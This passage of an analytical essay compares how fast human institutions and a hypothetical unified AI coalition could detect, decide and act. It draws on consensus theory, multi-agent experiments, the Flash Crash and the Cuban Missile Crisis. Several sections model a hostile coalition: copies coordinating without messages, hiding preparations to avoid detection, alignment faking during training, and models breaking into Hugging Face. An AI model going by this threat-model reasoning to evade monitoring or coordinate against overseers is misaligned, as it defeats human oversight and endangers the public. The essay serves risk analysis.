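and the agents need at least f + 1 rounds to be sure of it. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate both limits, which date from the early years of the field. Roughly speaking, each extra round lets agents check what others claimed to have heard in the round before, and each extra faulty agent can spoil one more layer of checks.

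A group therefore needs at least four agents and two rounds to tolerate one faulty agent, and at least 31 agents and eleven rounds to tolerate ten. If every round required 20,000 tokens of reasoning at 200 tokens a second, eleven rounds would last about 18 minutes. But agents can reason once and leave the exchange of votes to ordinary software, which completes a round in a fraction of a second. Databases spread across several cities already keep their copies consistent in much the same way, though most guard against crashes rather than false messages. The limits also describe the worst case, and methods that include random choices usually finish sooner.

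A coalition could avoid the problem by letting one agent decide and having the rest obey. R would then be 1. This is the fastest arrangement, but it fails if that agent is wrong or if someone switches it off or impersonates it.

### Experiments on whether language models agree

Language models can be bad at reaching agreement through discussion alone. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a very easy task. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and the rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Most of the groups that failed ran out of time.

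The larger of the two models in that experiment succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. When the instructions mentioned that some agents might be hostile, although none were, the larger model's success rate was 59.1%, compared with 75.4% without that warning, and agreement took about twice as long.

Anand and Pappas played a similar game with 15 honest agents, using an even smaller model. With two hostile agents added, a suitable method can provably reach agreement, but the honest agents managed it in only zero to eight of ten trials, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's answers. Agreement rose to ten out of ten when the researchers added a few lines of ordinary code that discard the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them. The hostile agents were pushing towards extreme numbers, which this filter removes, so a subtler opponent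 might get past it. But in another test the filter also raised success from 60% to 100% with no hostile agents, which indicates that the agents mostly lacked a good procedure.

These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so their success rates are weak evidence about a coalition of leading models. Group size does seem to matter less as models improve. De Marzo, Castellano and García studied agents that see their peers' opinions on a two-way choice and then pick a side. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives their formula for the chance that an agent picks a given option:

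P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the option's lead, the share of agents who support it minus the share who support the alternative. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. A small lead should grow if β is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2, and everyone updates at once. If β is 2, support for the leading option should grow from 60% to 69%, then 82%, then 93%. If β is 0.5, it should shrink to 55% and then 52% as the group drifts back towards an even split.

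For some models, β falls as the group grows, and groups beyond a critical size no longer reach consensus. De Marzo and his co-authors put that size at about 50 agents for Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024. More capable models reached consensus at every group size they tested, so the critical size for those models is at least about 1,000 agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to how well agents perceive the opinions of a large group. If so, showing each agent a running tally instead of a long list of opinions might raise the limit.

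A group can also agree quickly on something false. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes simulations with up to 10,000 agents, in which populations of four out of eight models confidently adopted false claims. The connections between agents did not explain the outcome. It is also hard to predict what a group will decide. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports 315 experiments in which agents reached consensus. The standard model of opinion, in which each person repeatedly averages their own view with their neighbours', predicted whether the group would end up for, against or neutral no better than guessing.

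### When a team does better than one agent

Even a team that agrees easily may do worse work than one agent on its own. The most systematic test of this is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and MIT. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers at the end. In another, an agent called an orchestrator handed out work and checked the results. In the remaining two, agents could talk to each other directly, one with an orchestrator and one without.

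The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The researchers gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. The latest version of the preprint gives the results for each benchmark.

| Tasks | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
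|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team under an orchestrator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although a lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages about these unnecessary tasks used up the budget. Coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, ranged from 58% for agents working separately to 515% for the team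 with both an orchestrator and direct conversation.

Whether a team helps may also depend on how well a single agent already does the task. The single agent scored only 35% on financial analysis and 32% on web research, where the best teams gained most, but 57% on the Minecraft tasks and 63% on the office tasks. Kim and colleagues found that this starting score was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. In the preprint, adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. This threshold correctly predicted the result for 94% of configurations on the software and command-line benchmarks, though the final version calls it a practical rule rather than a universal principle. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of the starting score from the effect of how well a task divides.

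Some widely quoted figures come from an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, which Kim and Liu (2026) described in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. Its statistical model accounted for about 51% of the variation in performance. The final version's model accounts for 37%, but it still identifies the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations held back to test it.

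Kim and Liu also reported that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. The later preprint describes these figures as estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that went wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent. An orchestrator still helps to contain mistakes, but it reduces them by much less than the drop from 17.2 to 4.4.

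The study measured accuracy, not speed, on a fixed computing budget. A coalition with plenty of spare chips could give every agent a full budget and lose less from dividing the work. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a much larger team of about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, solved a much harder problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down and produce speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

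The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take one agent 40 years at Claude Fable 5.2's speed. They also sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 for each of the 10,000 agents. That is one message per agent every 20 minutes if all of them ran throughout. An agent wrote about 48,000 tokens on average between messages, so most of the effort went into separate work. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026).

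Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, who made the main strategic choices. The agents therefore never had to agree among themselves on which problem to attack or when to change course. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours, which persuaded the staff to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.

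A search for a proof suits a large team because only one agent has to succeed. If each of 10,000 agents had a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one would find it is

1 − 0.999^10,000

or more than 99.99%. The failures do no harm, because a computer can reject a wrong proof, and nobody has to win an argument.

A choice such as whether to act now or wait has no such checker. The group has to combine its members' judgements before anyone knows which are right. If each agent has a 45% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of 101 independent agents would be right only about 16% of the time, and a larger vote would do worse. If the agents also weigh risks differently or want different things, there may be no right answer for them to find. The Navier–Stokes run is strong evidence that a large AI team can search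 quickly, but it gives little indication of how long the team would take to settle a dispute over strategy.

### Whether many AI systems would act as one

The shortest decision times are based on the assumption that the AI systems are united. Christiano's worry that a small group of AI systems could pool its efforts better than the human majority is based on the same assumption. It is uncertain whether real systems would be this united, but the case that they would be is strongest for copies of a single model.

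Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Every copy therefore starts with whatever goals training produced. Ministers in a coalition government start with different goals and spend much of their time bargaining over them.

Copies can also share memory. A person has to explain a plan to colleagues, but software can load one agent's entire working record into thousands of others. GPT-6 Astra can take in a million tokens at once, or about 1,500 pages according to Artificial Analysis. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read that much.

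Copies might also coordinate without messages because they reason alike. If two copies lose contact but know that they have the same evidence and instructions, each can treat its own conclusion as a good guide to the other's, so both could switch to the same fallback plan. Their reasoning would not match perfectly, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and a small early difference can grow.

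The usual objection is that copies rarely have the same evidence and instructions. One copy of a model may work for a bank while another works for the bank's regulator, and each sees documents the other doesn't. Even the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face together did not all cooperate.

Experiments support the objection, at least for agents without a good procedure. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* used a cooperative cooking game to test teams of copies of the same model and teams of different models. In both cases, larger models coordinated better only when the instructions spelled out how to collaborate. Without that guidance, even copies of the same model struggled to devise their own method, and coordination no longer improved steadily with model size.

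In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two share a job. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where every agent was instructed to help the others and lost nothing by doing so. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

These findings may not hold for long. Agents did better in both the cooking experiment and the number game when someone supplied a procedure, and a coalition has to write a good procedure only once for every member to use it. Developers also have commercial reasons to train agents that work well together.

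Agreement is harder for a coalition of models from rival developers, because its members have different weights and perhaps different goals, and none can assume that another would reason as it does. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that independently developed agents will probably need to communicate flexibly, because fixed protocols are too rigid for the variety of real situations. Flexible communication requires more text and probably more rounds of messages. Such a coalition might still agree faster than governments do, but its members would have to bargain and could defect.

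Copies have a weakness of their own, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* reports that two agents with different models, instructions or tools can match or beat sixteen identical ones. A standard formula from statistics shows how that can happen. If n agents make estimates whose errors all have a correlation of r with each other, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

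n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, sixteen agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of extra copies can bring the total above two.

A coalition could add different models to catch more of its errors, but it would then lose some of the common ground that lets copies agree quickly. If it uses only copies, opponents can deceive it more easily, because a deception that fools one copy may well fool them all.

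## How quickly an AI decision can be carried out

A group of AI agents might agree on a plan in minutes, but the plan has no effect until someone or something acts on it. A computer can send a payment or delete a file in well under a second, so a purely digital decision can be carried out almost as soon as it is made. A factory takes months or years to build, whether people or AI systems decide to build it.

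### The crash of 6 May 2010

During the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, automated systems acted faster than people, and the timing is well documented. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official report by two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

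Investors had been nervous all day about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

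The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and these traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. According to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts in the worst 15 seconds, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, so this trading let it sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

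At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

By then the selling had spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors and their software made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Most prices had recovered by 3:08, 36 minutes after the program started.

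In half a second, a person can barely notice that a number has changed, let alone find out why. The regulators' staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash of 6 May 2010 and a full report on 1 October, 148 days after the crash (SEC, 2010). However, the 148 days reflect the time needed for a careful investigation rather than the time needed to react, and the exchange did not need an explanation before it paused trading.

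The programs were neither unified nor intelligent. The seller's program followed a crude rule, and the others competed with it and with one another. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash second by second with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes the same way throughout. These traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

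The crash shows how much can follow from one human decision when software already has permission to act on it, but it gives little idea of what a unified AI coalition could do on purpose.

### AI and faster financial crises

Better software could make such episodes worse. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) expect that with AI, crises that might have taken days or weeks will take minutes or hours.

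In their model, each trader facing a shock either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches the financial system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. AI traders who run always get out in time, but human traders succeed only with probability p. If AI traders make up a share μ of the market, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

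θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c is half of b and human traders have a 60% chance of getting out in time. With only human traders, the threshold is 0.30. If half the traders are AI systems, it rises to 0.40, because faster traders do more damage to those who stay, which gives everyone more reason to leave early. A financial system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive the shock if all the traders were human, but not if half were AI systems.

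However, the formula has no time variable. It treats speed only as a better chance of getting out, so the forecast of minutes or hours is based on a broader argument about how fast AI can analyse and trade.

AI traders might also be less prone to panic. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund early. Simple programs that learned by trial and error withdrew early much more readily when the fund held risky bonds than when it held shares, under the same economic conditions. Language models reasoned about the situation and mostly stayed when conditions were good. They withdrew early only when that was efficient if the fund could sell its assets without heavy losses, but they failed to coordinate under middling conditions if selling was very costly.

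### What sets the pace in the physical world

Trading programs are fast partly because they already have accounts, money and permission to trade. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to access its systems and took three days to get in. Physical action usually requires much more than access to a computer.

Some experiments take a fixed time. Researchers testing a drug have to wait to see what happens to the patients, and faster analysis does not shorten the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to allow for this in their case for a tenfold acceleration of progress. In one version of their model, research effort depends on thinking (C) and on physical labour and equipment (P):

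research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

If thinking increased 1,000-fold and laboratories stayed the same, research effort would rise about 126-fold under a formula that assumes extra thinking can make up for missing experiments without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a harsher version, in which researchers run out of useful work while they wait for experiments that must be run one after another. In that version, ten million times as many researchers speed up progress only about 13-fold, before accounting for good ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that the case for a tenfold acceleration then "no longer seems clear".

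Manufacturing can also delay carrying out a decision. New power plants and high-tech factories take around one to three years to build, not counting the time needed to get permits. Tesla's Shanghai car factory was unusually fast at ten months. Finished goods then have to be shipped, and using AI to make decisions doesn't shorten a cargo ship's trip across the Pacific.

Robots could remove some of these delays, but there are few robots so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed in March 2025 that manufacturers were making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Robots have improved since then, and Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

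Until robots can do most physical work, AI systems will need people to do it. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how automated industry might grow, estimates that human workers under AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That would require many people to cooperate. Workers can refuse or quit, suppliers can turn down an order, and officials can withhold a permit.

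### How long AI's effects might take

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limits like these will spread AI's economic effects over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, which requires organisations to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on real roads.

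In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old.

In a direct reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system, and a survey that found AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't answer the point about working hours. In a stronger example from 2026, Binder says that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers where it needs robots and refitted factories.

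Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to address those barriers. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and that robots can therefore replace human labour. He calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it used 2017 production methods and reinvested its output in more machines.

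| Binder's scenario | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Fully automated economy | about 1 year |
| With construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Reinvesting only half its output | 20 months |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | about 4 years, then 2 more |

The first doubling of total production would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder argues that slow adoption could delay this growth by a few years but not prevent it. He also says that current AI is not close to the ability he assumes.

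The two sides are therefore partly measuring different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the invention of a method and follow its spread through the whole economy, while Binder's fastest rates apply once machines can do nearly all the work. His calculation is a good reason to doubt that growth must always take decades, but it doesn't show how soon an automated economy could begin.

Neither estimate settles how fast a hostile coalition could act. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves distinguish the argument about slow adoption, which concerns jobs, from their argument about resilience to misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). A coalition would need only the equipment and people that its plan required, some of which might already be available. It could act before every hospital and factory had adopted AI.

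If the AI group had to build its own industry, though, institutions would have more time. If that industry doubled once a year, it would grow by only about 7% in the 35 days one institution might take to respond, but more than ninefold in the 39 months the EU took with its AI Act. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that much more advanced industry might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week, but they are not confident that it would. With a 7-day doubling time, industry would grow 32-fold in 35 days, as in the original example.

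### Why staying unnoticed takes longer

A coalition that had to hide would act more slowly than one acting openly. It could not recruit people freely, ask for a lot of resources or respond to every opportunity, because any of these might attract attention. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a related possibility, in which AI systems pretend to share human goals during training and seek power only later. Waiting would delay those systems but make them less likely to be discovered.

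The risk also adds up. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that 100 actions all go unnoticed is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

The chance of avoiding discovery is below 1% for 500 actions. Monitoring that raised the risk per action to 2% would cut the chance for 100 actions to 13%. The coalition would have to abandon some useful actions or accept a high risk of discovery.

A coalition of AI systems that had to hide its preparations would move more slowly, but this would help people only if they detected it early. Otherwise, the coalition could prepare for months before an institution had anything to respond to, and could act at full speed once it no longer needed to hide.

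### People and AI at each stage

The human times below come from cases in the earlier sections. The AI decision times assume five rounds of discussion, and most of the other AI entries are rough estimates because nobody has timed a unified AI coalition.

| Stage | People, digital | AI, digital | People, physical | AI, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | days to months | seconds to hours, if it has the data | days to months | similar waits for tests or inspections, but faster analysis |
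| Acceptance | 55 days at OpenAI | unknown, perhaps minutes | 3 days to 16 weeks | unknown, perhaps minutes once evidence arrives |
| Decision | hours | 2 minutes to 3.5 hours | hours to years | 2 minutes to 3.5 hours, plus any bargaining with people |
| Implementation | hours | under a second to days | 5 days to more than a year | days to years |

AI has the clearest advantage in digital settings, where it could be faster at every stage. In physical settings, its advantage is mostly in the decision and acceptance stages.

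Comparing the time an AI group spends thinking with the months an institution needs to deploy a force is misleading, because the first is time spent deciding and the second is mostly time spent carrying out a decision. On that comparison, eight minutes of AI discussion is about 21,600 times shorter than the four months a typical unit of UN peacekeepers takes to arrive. But suppose people take 30 days to decide on a deployment and 120 days to carry it out. An AI coalition that decided in eight minutes but had to move the same equipment over the same distance would finish in about 120 days instead of 150, which is only 1.25 times as fast.

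The real gap could be larger, because governments spend some of the four months separately agreeing to send troops. A coalition that already controlled its equipment could skip those negotiations, but it would still have to move the equipment.

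## What time for deliberation buys

A government might take 30 days to reach a decision that AI agents could reach in eight minutes. Some of those days improve the decision and others only delay it, so whether the government should cut the time depends on how people use it.

### What deliberation does

Deliberation can produce options that nobody had at the start. When Cyprus blocked the EU's mission against piracy, two diplomats needed time to work out a version that used only EU equipment. Deliberation also exposes errors, since people who dislike a plan have a reason to look for its flaws. It includes the people a decision affects, who often know things the decision-makers don't. And people who have been heard are more likely to treat the result as binding, even if they argued against it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman without first hearing from the staff and Microsoft, who then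 made the decision unworkable.

Waiting alone does none of this. A problem that sits until the next board meeting is no better understood when the directors arrive. Notice periods are harder to classify. The 15 days' notice that the US Food and Drug Administration gives before an advisory meeting may be idle time for its own staff, but outsiders can use it to read the evidence and prepare objections. Not every debate counts as deliberation either. The British MP who had ten minutes to read the steel bill could hardly have found its mistakes.

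### When to stop

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a group that decided at once would choose wrongly with probability p0, and each day of deliberation removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. After t days the chance of error is

p0 e^(−kt)

where k measures how fast deliberation removes errors. If an error costs C and each day of delay costs d, the expected total cost is

C p0 e^(−kt) + d t

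The group should stop when a little more deliberation would cost as much as it saves, which happens at

t = (1/k) ln(k p0 C / d)

In an invented case, the group starts with a 40% chance of error and k is 0.5, so each day removes about 39% of the remaining risk. An error costs 100 and each day of delay costs 2. The best time to stop is after about 4.6 days, when the chance of error is 4% and the expected total cost has fallen from 40 to about 13. If the group continued for ten days, it would make almost no errors, but its expected total cost would rise to about 20.

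| Change to the example | Best time to stop | Chance of error left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 days | 4% |
| An error costs ten times as much | 9.2 days | 0.4% |
| Delay costs ten times as much | at once | 40% |
| Deliberation works twice as fast (k = 1) | 3 days | 2% |
| Delay costs ten times as much and k = 1 | 17 hours | 20% |

A group that deliberates twice as well as another should normally stop sooner, and will still make fewer mistakes. But when delay is very harmful, the better group should spend 17 hours on a choice that the other group should make at once, because it gains more from its first hours of deliberation.

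If AI agents removed errors 1,000 times as fast as the people in the original example, they should stop deliberating after about 27 minutes, with almost no risk left. This assumes they can find the errors by thinking alone. If they need a new photograph or a test result, the rate of error removal, k, depends on when that evidence arrives.

The model does not account for the fact that real groups run out of useful things to say, and that some talk themselves into a worse choice. It also assumes that the harm from delay builds up day by day, when it often jumps at a deadline. More seriously, the model leaves out legitimacy, so a correct decision counts as a success even if the people who have to carry it out refuse.

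The model also assigns every error the same cost C, whether or not anyone can undo it. Leaders who can reverse a mistake the next day can act early and learn from the result, but longer deliberation is justified when they can't. In some crises, leaders can take a step they can undo and keep deliberating while they see what it does, as President Kennedy did in 1962.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

On Tuesday 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, who argued in secret for most of a week. His brother Robert, the attorney general, was one of them. *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), Robert's memoir of the crisis, describes how the advisers' opinions changed.

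| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 16 October | Most advisers favour an air strike. The idea of a naval blockade comes up. |
| Wednesday 17 October | New photographs show at least 16 missiles, which could be ready within a week. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argues for a blockade. |
| Thursday 18 October | By night a majority favours a blockade. The president's questions reopen the argument, and he sends the group back to work. |
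| Friday 19 October | Advisers split into groups, write rival plans and criticise each other's. |
| Saturday 20 October | The president chooses the blockade. |
| Monday 22 October | He announces it on television. |

Kennedy kept the air strike in reserve. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, he told his team on the Saturday to make a strike possible within 48 to 72 hours. The blockade began on 24 October, and four days later the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles.

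The extra time did more to expose problems with the air strike than to find the blockade, which someone had proposed on the first day. McNamara reported that the military thought it impractical to hit the missile sites alone, so a strike would have to cover every military installation in Cuba and would eventually lead to an invasion. Until Sunday 21 October, Kennedy had worried that a blockade would leave the missiles in place. That day, an air force general told him that even a major attack might miss some of them.

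Diplomats also used the time to prepare their case to the Organization of American States, which backed the blockade unanimously on 23 October and gave it a legal basis.

Robert Kennedy believed that if the group had needed to decide within 24 hours, its choice would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse quote this remark in support of their compressed-century argument. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis*, Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of the crisis, reports that Robert Kennedy was also sure his brother would have chosen an air strike and then an invasion if he had decided within the first 48 hours. The Soviet commander in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, and Allison thinks he would almost certainly have used them. The president still did not know about these weapons after six days of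 argument in Washington, and much longer deliberation might not have revealed them.

Congressional leaders, who had no time to deliberate, offer a rough comparison. The president told them about the missiles shortly before his speech, and many of them called for an attack or an invasion. He remarked afterwards that his own advisers had reacted in much the same way on the first Tuesday. But the heads of the armed forces had the same six days as everyone else and still wanted to attack.

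Historians who have studied the recordings distrust the memoir, which presents its author as a steady opponent of the air strike. White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, shows that Robert Kennedy began by favouring an invasion. McNamara introduced the idea of a blockade, and George Ball, a senior diplomat, first compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. By White's account, Kennedy came to support the blockade on the Thursday and argued for it passionately on the Friday, though he wavered afterwards. A History News Network article about the recordings goes further, calling him a leading hawk throughout and quoting him as saying that same Friday that it would be better to face the Soviet threat "now".

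These corrections weaken the memoir's account of who deserves credit more than its point about time. White also finds that the advisers and the president, who had initially thought an air strike unavoidable, moved from military action towards a blockade during the first few days. If White is right, the extra days changed Robert Kennedy's mind too. Still, the 24-hour claim is one participant's guess about something that never happened. McNamara had already made his proposal, and the president might have accepted it under pressure.

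The president could deliberate for six days because the missiles were not yet ready and the news had not leaked. He personally persuaded several newspapers to withhold what they knew. In the model's terms, delay did little harm for about a week.

### Fast and slow computer firms

Groups can also get more done in each day of deliberation. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) traced ten major decisions at eight microcomputer firms in the mid-1980s, using interviews with every member of their top management. Four firms decided in six weeks to four months. The other four took six to eighteen months to make similar choices, such as whether to develop a new product.

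The fast deciders in these firms used more information than the slow ones, although many researchers had assumed that fast deciders save time by considering less. They tracked orders, cash and stock daily or weekly, so they already knew the state of the business when a big decision arrived. One of the slow firms, by contrast, spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

The fast firms also compared more options at the same time. One that needed cash negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and a share offering. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly made a deal with another, and the whole decision took three months. A slow firm explored a single product option for nine months, and when that fell through, it needed five more months to find a replacement.

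Managers in the fast firms disagreed no less often than those in the slow firms, but if they couldn't reach a consensus, the chief executive decided after hearing everyone. An executive at one of the slow firms complained that consensus "gave everyone veto power". Eisenhardt found that most executives wanted a voice but were happy to leave the choice to someone else, except in their own area. If that holds more widely, an institution can keep much of the legitimacy that comes from consultation without giving everyone a veto.

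The fast firms also performed better, but Eisenhardt calls this evidence "tenuous". Eight firms in one industry are too few to show that fast decisions improve performance, and firms in trouble may decide slowly because their managers have more to argue about. One slow firm recovered after a new chief executive sped up its decisions, but he also made other changes.

Larger studies partly support her. Baum and Wally (2003) followed 318 chief executives over four years and found that fast decisions predicted later growth and profit. *Fast or Slow* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) pooled 127 studies of speed in firms and found that the average effect of decision speed on performance was 0.21. If that figure is a correlation, as is usual in such work, differences in decision speed account for only about 4% of the variation in performance.

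The average also hides cases in which speed does harm. In *Deciding Fast*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) examined 117 decisions at British firms, asking one manager how quickly each decision was made and another how well it turned out. Quick decisions turned out better in fast-changing markets with plenty of room to grow, but worse in equally fast-changing markets that were short of resources and opportunities. The researchers argue that this is because a firm with money to spare can correct a bad choice, while a firm without it may not survive one. A government facing a dangerous AI system would probably be closer to the second kind of firm, with events moving quickly and few chances to repair a mistake.

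### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

Few decisions are harder to repair than a nuclear launch or allow less time. A missile aimed at the United States would take 30 minutes to arrive, or 15 if it came from a submarine nearby, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Welna (2017) reports that a warning team in Colorado has three minutes to judge whether an alarm is real. The president would then have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated roughly six minutes in an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly.

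Only the president can give the order. As the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis points out, nobody can call it back if the warning turns out to be false. In those minutes advisers can describe the options planners prepared earlier, but they can hardly think of new ones, check the evidence thoroughly or consult an ally.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed any launches, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

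Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to starting a war. He was right that the alarm was false, but he later said he had been far from certain. When a system gives people so little time, the outcome depends heavily on the judgment of whoever is on duty.

At Congress's direction, the Institute for Defense Analyses studied how to give American presidents more time to decide. Much of the hurry arises because incoming warheads could destroy land-based missiles before they leave the ground. A president willing to lose those missiles could wait for proof of an attack and answer with submarines at sea. That would reduce the disadvantage of waiting without requiring anyone to think faster. However, an attack could also destroy the communications a president needs to give the order.

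A short time limit is much safer when people can undo what happens when time runs out. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, running out of time only pauses a test.

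## Emergency powers as a way to act faster

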